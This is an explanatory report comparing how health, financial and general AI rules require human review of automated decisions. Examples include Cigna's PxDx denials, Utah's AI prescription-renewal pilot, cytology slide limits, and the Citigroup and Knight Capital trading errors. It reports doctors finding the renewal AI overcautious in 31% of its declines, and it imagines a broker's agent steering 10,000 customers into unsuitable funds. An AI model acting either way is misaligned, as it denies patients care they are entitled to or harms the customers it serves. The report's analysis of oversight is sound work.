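Rules on insurers are much more specific about when a human must act. They usually let software approve a claim on its own but require the insurer to involve a clinician before refusing one as not medically necessary. This makes sense if the main worry is that patients will go without treatment they need, since a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled Americans. Under federal regulations, a physician or other suitable professional with expertise in the relevant field must review a request before a plan refuses it as not medically necessary. The plan must also consider the patient's medical history. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told plans that they could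 use algorithms to assist with these decisions. It said, for example, that a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital, but may not stop paying for the care based on the prediction alone.

CMS also started using AI in traditional Medicare in January 2026, through its WISeR pilot in six states. The pilot covers a few services that CMS considers prone to waste, including skin substitutes and some knee operations. Technology companies check requests for these services with AI and other tools, but a licensed clinician must make the decision if a service is found not to qualify for payment. The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves, so that clinician works for a business that profits from refusals. CMS says it audits the companies and adjusts their pay for quality. That should help, though using a reviewer with no stake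 in the result would be simpler.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The law also requires this person to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

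Other states have since passed similar laws with different wording. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a denial. Texas goes further and forbids an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. In Arizona, a medical director must personally review a denial and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer that adds a quick human signature can argue that the AI was not the sole basis. Arizona's is stricter, but an outsider would still struggle to tell whether a director who agreed with the software had exercised independent judgment.

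These laws also do not cover many patients. State insurance law generally does not apply when an employer pays its workers' medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to handle the claims. Most Americans with job-based insurance are in such plans. For Medicare Advantage, federal rules mostly override state ones.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

A lawsuit against the insurer Cigna concerns a promise of human review that specified when review was needed and who would do it, but not what it had to involve. Cigna's policies stated that a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, would decide whether care was medically necessary. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors were using a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to reject claims in bulk without opening patients' files. Doctors reportedly denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months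 in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports a claim that one medical director rejected 60,000 requests in a month.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take doctors 100 hours, and 60,000 take 20 hours. If the director who had 60,000 cases in a month had spent ten minutes on each, they would have taken 10,000 hours, which is a month's work for about 60 full-time doctors. The insurer could not have kept the same output with a conscientious reviewer in that job.

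Cigna disputes much of this. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides state their case, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says PxDx speeds up approvals and identifies claims whose diagnosis codes do not match Cigna's published coverage policies. According to Cigna, a medical director then looks at the procedure, the diagnosis, the policy and other basic information before signing off the denial. Cigna also says its directors can and would reverse a denial on appeal if the patient supplied evidence that the care was necessary.

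This defence is better than it may sound, because a doctor has little to deliberate about if a policy covers a test only for three diagnoses and the claim lists a fourth. But the patient's file may contain a good reason for the test that the diagnosis code leaves out, which is presumably why anyone would want a doctor to decide. In its point about appeals, Cigna concedes that such evidence could change the decision, but it leaves the patient to find that out and send the evidence in.

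Cigna argued that a medical director had made each decision, as the policies required, because its doctors used PxDx to deny the claims. In March 2025, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this argument. Judge Drozd held that a medical director does not make a decision if an algorithm makes it and the director merely "pushes the button". The judge added that Cigna's reading would be an abuse of discretion even if the law gave the company wide discretion to interpret its own plans.

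At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account of the facts is true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the benefits themselves because they had not identified terms in their plans that covered the treatment. Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx because Cigna's evidence showed that it had not used the system on their claims. The remaining claims are that Cigna broke its duty to plan members by not following the plans, and that it violated California's unfair competition law.

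The second claim rests on a California statute that predates SB 1120 and allowed only a competent licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. California law therefore required the use of a doctor throughout the period ProPublica described. SB 1120 improves on that statute by listing what the doctor must consider, but it sets no minimum time and no maximum number of cases.

In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that the plaintiffs ask the court on 29 October to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and finish arguing the point in March 2027. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the plaintiffs sued. A court can interpret a bare promise as requiring real review, but the insurer may have used the disputed process for years before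 it does.

### Eye screening without a doctor

Some medical AI works with no clinician checking its result. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which analyses photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software's result is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen them again in 12 months.

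A human examines the patient's eyes only if the result is positive or the photographs are too poor to analyse. The FDA accepted this rule based on a trial of 900 patients, in which the software detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. At that rate, about 26 of every 200 patients with more than mild disease would get a negative result, and no specialist would look at their photographs before the next screening.

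That could still be a worthwhile trade-off. Many people with diabetes skip the yearly eye examination, and a fairly accurate test at their usual clinic is better than none. The eye disease also tends to progress slowly, so a second screening a year later will catch some of the misses. The oversight took place before the device went on sale, when the FDA compared its results with fixed targets. Clinics do not have to have a specialist recheck a share of the negative results, although they may choose to.

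### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic removes doctors from prescription renewals in stages. Patients ask a chatbot to renew a prescription for one of about 190 common drugs, such as statins, antidepressants and birth control pills. The AI checks the patient's identity and old prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health, and decides whether to renew. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

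State law normally requires a licensed professional to authorise a renewal. Utah waived that requirement in a contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which despite its title the parties signed in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. Human review falls in three phases:

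| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In every phase, the AI must pass complex or contradictory cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for one.

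Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same figures as the contract, 250 patients in real time and 1,000 afterwards, but other accounts differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would make the first phase much longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two.

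Doctronic wrote this protocol itself, in its application to the state. The contract resembles a deferring clause in that way, but it attaches the protocol as a schedule, and the state must approve any change in writing. The company can't shorten phase one on its own just because its doctors are busy. It must also send the state a monthly report, and either side can end the pilot at any time for any reason. These terms make the deployer's own policy close to a binding minimum while the contract lasts.

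The protocol lists measures of success, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that the AI must reach before doctors reduce their oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) promises that Doctronic must first show "consistent safety" in phase one. State officials will have to decide what counts as consistent safety when they see the results.

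Early results come from Doctronic's own doctors. Fierce Healthcare reports that over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The 97% figure somewhat overstates the AI's performance, because the second doctor saw only cases the first had not approved, and the extra review could therefore only raise the rate.

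These figures give a rough idea of what phase three would catch. Of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 for renewal, and in about 22 of those neither doctor would have been satisfied. A random check of 5–10% would include one or two of the 22. That may be enough to notice the system getting worse over many months, but it would not protect most of those patients. However, a doctor may want more information about a prescription that is not dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months in, reports no serious safety incidents and no disagreements that carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk.

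Doctors also thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This would help patients who now have to wait for a doctor, but it would also mean that fewer cases reach one. The protocol sets no number for the AI's internal safety thresholds, so it is unclear whether the company would need the state's approval to make this change.

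In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill calls for clinical judgment, and that patients who renew without it may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". It also complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand. The state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still approving every renewal, which met the usual standard of care. This reasoning addressed the immediate safety concern but not the board's objection to later phases. Officials and the board have since formed a joint working group, and the state has started an independent review of the data. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

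### The 100-slide limit

Laboratories in the United States have had a numerical minimum for human review since the early 1990s. In cervical cancer screening, a specialist called a cytotechnologist examines slides of cells under a microscope for abnormalities. Most slides are normal, so it is easy to go too fast and miss something. In 1988, after press reports about laboratories that paid staff by the slide and missed cancers, Congress ordered a national limit on how many slides a person could screen. The current rule is section 493.1274 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

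The rule allows one person to examine at most 100 slides in any 24 hours, over no less than an eight-hour workday. The total includes slides that the person reads at a second job in another laboratory. Someone who spends less than eight hours reading slides gets a proportionally lower limit:

maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

The limit for a six-hour shift is 6 × 100 ÷ 8 = 75 slides, and it is the same for an employee who works eight hours but spends two on other duties. The formula allows 12.5 slides an hour, or an average of 4 minutes 48 seconds each. At that pace, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 24,000 hours instead of 100. Checking a billing code is much quicker than searching a slide, so the slide figure would be wrong for insurance claims, but a regulator could use the same formula with a different number.

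The national figure of 100 is only a ceiling. The laboratory's technical supervisor, usually a senior pathologist, must set a personal limit for each reader based on that reader's accuracy, and reconsider it at least every six months. The regulation expressly forbids laboratories to treat 100 as a performance target. A single limit for the whole staff does not comply, because the supervisor has to assess each person.

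The supervisor gets much of the evidence for this from a second requirement, that a qualified person rescreen at least 10% of the cervical cases that cytotechnologists have called negative. The sample must include some cases picked at random and some from patients at high risk of cervical cancer, and the laboratory may not report these results until the second reader has finished. If a reader calls 70 slides negative in a shift, a second person would look at about seven of them. This won't catch most of the first reader's mistakes, but the supervisor learns from it who is making them and must then lower that person's limit if necessary. A technical supervisor must also confirm the slides that a reader finds abnormal.

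States and laboratories can be stricter than the federal rule. New York proposes a maximum of 80 gynaecological slides in an eight-hour day, prorated in the same way, in the Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026). (The Wadsworth Center is the state's public health laboratory.) Suppose that a New York supervisor finds one reader somewhat less accurate than the others and sets a personal limit of 72. The limits would then be:

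| Hours reading slides | Federal maximum | New York's proposed maximum | This reader's limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 100 | 80 | 72 |
| 6 | 75 | 60 | 54 |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 36 |

The lowest number in each row applies. The laboratory can still use its discretion to lower a reader's limit, rescreen 20% of negatives instead of 10%, or give difficult slides to its best staff. It can't exceed the federal maximum, even during a busy week. A clause that deferred to the laboratory's own policy would let it raise the limit as well as lower it.

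Inspectors can check all this from paperwork, because laboratories must record how many slides each person examined and over how many hours. A *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024) cited one laboratory for failing to establish and follow written policies for prorating the limit and keeping these records. The records do not prove that anyone read the slides carefully, since a person could rush through 60 in the morning, slow down in the afternoon, and still have an acceptable daily record. Rescreening is partly meant to catch careless reading that the slide count does not reveal.

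Fixed numbers can also go out of date. In a comment to a federal advisory committee, Roberson (2012) asked for flexibility because the slide limit dated from before automated screening. By then FDA had already allowed some flexibility for newer machines, which scan a slide and show the reader the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. The reader examines the whole slide only if something in those areas looks wrong. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, FDA set a limit of 200 slides a day for the first such machine in 2003 and 170 for a competing machine about five years later.

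Laboratories then had to work out how to count slides that a reader had examined in both ways. Federal regulators decided that a slide counts as half if the reader looks only at the areas the machine picked, as one if the reader examines it fully by hand, and as one and a half if the reader does both. The laboratory gets credit for the time the machine saves, but regulators set the rate. If a reader examines 120 slides with the machine and has to read 30 of them in full as well, the total is 90 × 0.5 + 30 × 1.5 = 90, which is within the limit for an eight-hour day but over the 75 allowed in six hours.

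## Who decides when a human must check an algorithm in a bank or a trading firm?

The firm usually decides. Financial rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom mostly tell a bank or broker to write controls and procedures suited to its business. A regulator can punish the firm if these are poor or if staff ignore them. Scholars call this management-based regulation. The rules seldom require a person to approve what an algorithm does. Some require automatic limits instead, because a person is too slow to stop a program that sends thousands of orders a minute.

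These are deferring clauses, but they require a firm to have a good enough policy as well as follow it. If the invented bank were under such a rule and raised its threshold for human approval of loans from $20,000 to $100,000, a supervisor could ask why 1,440 loans a month no longer needed a loan officer, and could penalise the bank if it had no good answer.

### Written procedures at brokerage firms

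FINRA Rule 3110, the US rule on how brokerage firms supervise their business, requires a human, the registered principal, to review all of a firm's securities transactions. A supplementary note lets the firm use a "risk-based" system, in which the principal looks closely only at the areas with the most numerous and most serious risks of violations. The firm chooses those areas, though the system must be reasonably designed. Some allowance of this kind is unavoidable, because if a firm made 10,000 trades a day, a principal who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 28 hours.

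The rule is stricter about emails and other correspondence. The firm's records must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and anything the firm did about a significant problem. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". That is a low standard, but many oversight clauses have none, and adding it to them would at least rule out approving a file unread.

FINRA also judges the choices it leaves to firms. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA criticises firms for setting surveillance thresholds too high or too low to pick out meaningful activity, for not revisiting them when the business changes, and for putting too few resources into reviewing alerts. These findings concern market manipulation, where software flags suspicious trades and a person then examines them. A firm could follow its procedures exactly and still break the rule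 if it set the threshold so high that its staff never had anything to examine.

### Limits on automated orders

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires these brokers to have controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to limit their financial exposure. A broker's software must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, as well as orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate other orders.

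The rule requires only that the thresholds be "appropriate", and it does not require anyone to approve an order. The human check comes once a year, when the broker reviews its controls and the chief executive certifies that they comply. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, this certification is based on firms' periodic tests of their controls. The chief executive will not have checked most of the controls personally, but has a strong reason to ask whether someone else did.

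MiFID II, the EU's main securities law, has applied since January 2018 and requires "appropriate" trading thresholds and limits. A detailed regulation under it lists the controls a firm must have, though the firm still chooses most of the numbers. The controls include limits on the price, value and volume of each order and on the number of messages the firm sends to an exchange. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Both the trader in charge and independent risk staff must monitor trading as it happens, and alerts must reach them within five seconds.

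Two provisions of the EU regulation require a person to act. A firm must cap how many times a trading strategy can run automatically, and a system that reaches the cap shuts down until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm can also send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk staff must first verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. This waiver is much narrower than the one in the Pentagon's weapons directive, which can exempt a whole type of weapon from senior review.

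### Guidance on banks' models

Bank supervisors use "model" to mean a statistical method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, guidance that called for independent experts to test American banks' models before and during use. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the two other main federal bank regulators replaced that guidance.

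The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the older text's central idea of "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. But the guidance sets no "enforceable standards", and banks will not face "supervisory criticism" for disregarding it. Examiners can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

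The legal change is smaller than it sounds, because guidance was never binding and the regulators had already stated this in rules they adopted in 2021. But a bank's risk staff may now find it harder to insist on a test that delays a profitable product.

The bank also decides which models are material enough to need rigorous oversight. It may use a model before anyone has validated it for reasons such as "an urgent business need", though the guidance then recommends extra controls, such as limits on the model's use. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that the regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models.

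A footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and AI agents from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". For these systems, the bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that this leaves bankers to work out for themselves how to handle agents. The objection is fair, because the guidance covers a conventional model that estimates a borrower's risk of default but not an agent that reads the estimate and grants the loan. For agents, the American rules come close to simply deferring to the bank's own policy, although the general ban on unsafe practices and the laws on particular products still apply.

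The four sets of rules leave different parts of the oversight requirement to the firm:

| Part of the clause | FINRA Rule 3110 | Market access rule | EU algorithmic trading rules | US model guidance of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | All trades, but the firm chooses which get a close look | The firm sets the limits at which software rejects orders | The firm sets most limits; a person must restart a system that reaches its cap | The bank decides which models are material |
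| Standard | "Reasonably designed" procedures; opening a message is not enough | "Appropriate" limits | A list of required controls | The bank decides, with advice |
| Reviewer | A registered principal whom the firm appoints | The chief executive, for the yearly certificate | The trader and independent risk staff | The bank chooses, preferably someone independent |
| Exceptions and waivers | The firm, with written reasons | The firm, by resetting its limits | The firm, one trade at a time, with two sign-offs | The bank |
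| Power to amend | The firm | The firm | The firm, within the list | The bank |
| Who checks | The firm, then FINRA | The firm, then the SEC and FINRA | The firm, then a national regulator | The bank, then examiners, but not against the guidance |

### What supervisors say about AI agents

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has been fairly encouraging about AI agents. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC as saying that banks "may consider expanding their use" of generative AI and agents "for material financial decisions". The OCC also warned that these systems are hard to explain and validate. The three bank regulators planned a formal request for information about banks' use of AI. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* notes that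 such a request imposes no new rules.

FINRA's 2026 report listed AI agents that act "without human validation and approval" among its risks. It said firms might consider "where to have 'human in the loop' agent oversight protocols", which leaves firms to decide when a human must check an agent. In a blog post the following month, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA conceded that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision relies on.

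FINRA was more specific in its 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026. Its suggestions include keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments or changes to customer accounts, giving them only narrow access elsewhere, logging their activity in detail, and establishing clear authority to shut an agent down (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). An agent restricted in this way could not place a trade, so nobody would have to decide which of its trades needed approval. But these are suggestions, and a firm does not break a rule simply by letting its agents trade.

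A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. According to *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026), few firms had clear policies on human oversight of AI by August 2026. A rule that defers to a firm's AI policy will therefore often have nothing to defer to, although FINRA can treat the missing policy as a fault in the firm's procedures.

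Singapore's guidelines are more comprehensive, covering every financial institution and all forms of AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed them in November 2025. Under the guidelines, firms should manage AI risks proportionately, with controls that include human oversight, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in an index of digital regulation, reports that the authority issued the final version on 7 October 2026, with the requirements on oversight and risk management systems taking effect in October 2027 and the controls over an AI system's life cycle in October 2028. Each firm still makes the first judgment about which decisions need a person, because its controls need only be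 proportionate. The guidelines do not have the force of law either, though the authority considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk.

British regulators have preferred to apply their existing rules to AI. These include a duty to seek good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for their part of the business. The rules do not specify which of an AI agent's actions a human must approve, but they make it harder for a senior manager to blame the agent afterwards. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised the regulators' approach as "wait-and-see" and asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, for practical guidance by the end of the year.

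### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Two trading failures show how the firm's own choices can go wrong. In each, a program carried out an error far faster than people could respond, though neither involved modern AI.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the value into the field for the number of units, and so created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), which explains why the FCA fined the firm, traces what happened to the order:

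| Step | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| The trader enters the order | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system stop part of it | $248 billion |
| The trader confirms the rest | $196 billion |
| The trading system blocks seven more orders | About $7 billion |
| An algorithm starts selling the remainder in small pieces | $189 billion |
| Other controls suspend 242 orders while it runs | $163 billion |
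| Citigroup sells shares before the trader cancels | $1.4 billion |

A hard block is a limit that a trader can't override, while a soft block is a warning that a trader can dismiss. The system displayed 711 warnings in a pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms, counted 65 hard blocks among the 711. The trader overrode the rest without having to scroll. At two seconds each, reading the whole list would have taken about 24 minutes. A second window then showed a total of roughly $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

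A human therefore approved this order twice. The reviewer was also the person who wanted the trade, and the window made it easier to approve the warnings than to read them. The hard blocks, which required no human judgment at the time, stopped more than half of the order.

Citigroup had set those blocks itself, and some were badly chosen. Its hard limit for each company's shares was $2 billion. If the trader had spread the $444 billion evenly over the 349 companies, each order would have been about $1.3 billion, and the limit would have stopped none of them. The firm later cut it to $250 million, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), but a basket of 349 companies could still reach $87 billion without exceeding any single limit. The most important control was a hard limit on the whole basket, which Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had since 2013 but the London desk lacked.

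Another control, which suspended orders during trading, had become too loose. Citigroup raised the control's threshold when markets grew volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, then failed to monitor whether the new level was still effective. The firm had a good reason for the increase, but it could leave it in place for two years because no outside rule set an expiry date.

The team responsible for monitoring the trading was also on leave and had handed over to another desk, which did not escalate 284 alerts. A separate risk team's system filtered out most of the suspension alerts, and that team did not email its colleagues until 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the order. By then a leading index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

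The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. A barrister who advised the PRA describes the PRA's fine as its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules (11KBW (2024)). Those rules use almost the same words as MiFID II and require "appropriate trading thresholds and limits". Both regulators could therefore punish Citigroup for its choice of limits, even though several of its controls had worked as designed.

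The PRA had been complaining about the firm's trading controls since 2018. In May of that year, Citigroup bought two million shares for a client without setting a price limit or making the matching sale, and lost $2.7 million. It then required a senior head of desk to approve orders that had no price limit. The rule was sensible, but it covered only that kind of order, and four years later a much larger order of a different kind did not need a senior person's approval. Citigroup had, however, fixed most of the problems that its own auditors and risk staff identified, and it kept the PRA informed throughout.

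### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares in 2012. That summer it updated the software that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On 1 August that server ran an abandoned function that kept sending orders without detecting that Knight had already filled them.

According to the SEC's enforcement order of October 2013, the server was processing 212 small orders from retail customers. In about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want, and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. Knight lost more than $460 million, needed an emergency rescue by investors, and merged with a competitor the following year.

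Knight had set a $2 million limit on the total position in the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but the position grew to more than 3,000 times that. Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so the orders continued after the position exceeded it. The firm relied on people to watch the account on a screen that produced no automatic alerts. Senior staff saw the position growing soon after the market opened, but could not quickly work out where it came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse.

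Before trading began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had not designed them as alerts. The firm also had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check that the new code was on every server, a form of human oversight that would have taken little effort.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Compared with Citigroup, Knight had far less automatic protection:

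| | Citigroup, 2022 | Knight, 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the firm meant to trade | $58 million | 212 small customer orders |
| What its systems attempted | $444 billion | Millions of orders |
| What its own controls blocked at entry | $255 billion | Nothing, on the basis of its position limit |
| What it traded | $1.4 billion of sales | About $6.65 billion of unwanted positions |
| Limit the firm had set for itself | $2 billion for each company's shares | $2 million for the account, not connected to order entry |
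| Loss | $48 million | More than $460 million |
| Fines | £61.6 million in total | $12 million |

### Limits that no firm can change

American exchanges also apply limits that a broker cannot change or opt out of. Two of these limits took effect in April 2013, eight months after Knight's loss.

Price bands, formally called Limit Up-Limit Down, prevent a stock from trading too far above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is normally 5% either way for the largest companies' shares priced above $3, 10% for most other stocks above $3, and wider for cheaper stocks. Some bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. If the best offers to buy or sell stay at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

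A market-wide halt depends on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 7% | Trading in all stocks stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3.25 pm or later |
| 13% | The same again |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The first type of halt occurred four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The exchanges and FINRA wrote the price-band rules together, and the SEC must approve any change, so a firm can't set the limits aside when they are inconvenient. People can use a pause to find out what has gone wrong, but the rules don't require them to.

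European exchanges must also be able to halt trading when prices move sharply, but no common set of percentages applies across the EU. The American percentages would not necessarily have halted trading after Citigroup's mistake, because the index fell 4%, well short of 7%. The bands on individual stocks might still have slowed the worst falls.

### Compared with a bare deferring clause

In May 2022, Citigroup probably would not have broken a rule that only required it to follow its own policy on human approval, because its system let traders dismiss soft warnings, as the trader did. The regulators could fine Citigroup because they had a standard of their own. This is the main advantage of the financial model, and it does not require a regulator to know the right limit for every trading desk in advance. OpenAI has no comparable standard to use against the Pentagon if the Pentagon follows a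 weak policy on human control of weapons.

The model also lets firms use what they know about their own business. A limit of $250 million for each company's shares may be sensible for a large international bank but far too high for a small broker. The European approach seems the best of the four, because it names the controls every firm must have and lets the firm set most of the numbers. A regulator can then see at once if a control is missing, and has to argue only about whether the existing ones are strict enough.

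But inspection is slow. The PRA repeatedly warned Citigroup over four years without securing a hard limit on basket size, and the fines came two years after the error. Supervisors also see only some of a firm's controls, often through documents the firm wrote, and a control can look adequate on paper until it is tested. Knight's $2 million limit, for example, would have looked strict on paper, even though it was not connected to controls that could block orders.

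Supervisors also cannot count on a firm's self-interest to make up for this. Knight's own money was at risk and it still did not build an automatic stop. The incentive is weaker where customers bear the loss, as they may when an AI agent gives advice. Suppose a broker's agent persuades 10,000 customers to put $5,000 each into an unsuitable fund, for a total of $50 million. Each order is normal in price and size, so no order limit or trading halt would stop the sales. US rules forbid brokers to make unsuitable recommendations, so the broker would be liable. But the broker also decides how many of the agent's conversations a person should read, and the chance of someone noticing before the 10,000th sale would depend on that decision.

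## What do general AI laws and developers' usage terms leave to the deployer?

General AI laws mostly let the deployer decide how closely a person checks each decision, and some apply only when no person is meaningfully involved in the decision. They set firmer rules on who may do the checking and on whether someone refused a loan or a job can ask for human intervention. Developers' usage policies also require human review of high-stakes decisions, but they barely define that review, and the developer can seldom tell whether it happened.

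### The EU AI Act: the developer designs, the deployer finds the staff

The AI Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that score loan applicants, sort job applications or assess claims for public benefits. Article 14 requires the developer to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The developer builds some oversight measures into the product and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

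*Article 26*, in the European Commission's web edition of the Act, requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think that following the instructions may endanger people's health, safety or rights.

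Paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities", but only for the purpose of implementing the oversight measures the developer indicated. The deployer therefore arranges the staff for whatever human involvement the developer specifies. If the instructions for a credit-scoring system call for a person to check every refusal, a bank may choose who does it but can't drop the check. If they call only for someone to monitor the results, the bank could have one employee watch a dashboard while the system makes 10,000 decisions a month.

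Developers have a commercial reason to write looser instructions, because customers will prefer a system that needs fewer staff. A bank that builds its own model also writes the instructions it has to follow. National regulators can object that the oversight measures are out of proportion to the risk, and can fine a large deployer that breaches Article 26 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A financial institution, though, meets its duty to monitor by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law, which leave much to the institution.

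None of these duties applies yet. Most were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that this law was in force by late July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products covered by EU safety law. Many systems that reach the market before their deadline will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly.

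### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) sets a real minimum for human oversight by requiring two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. It covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying someone by their face or another bodily feature, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. It does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

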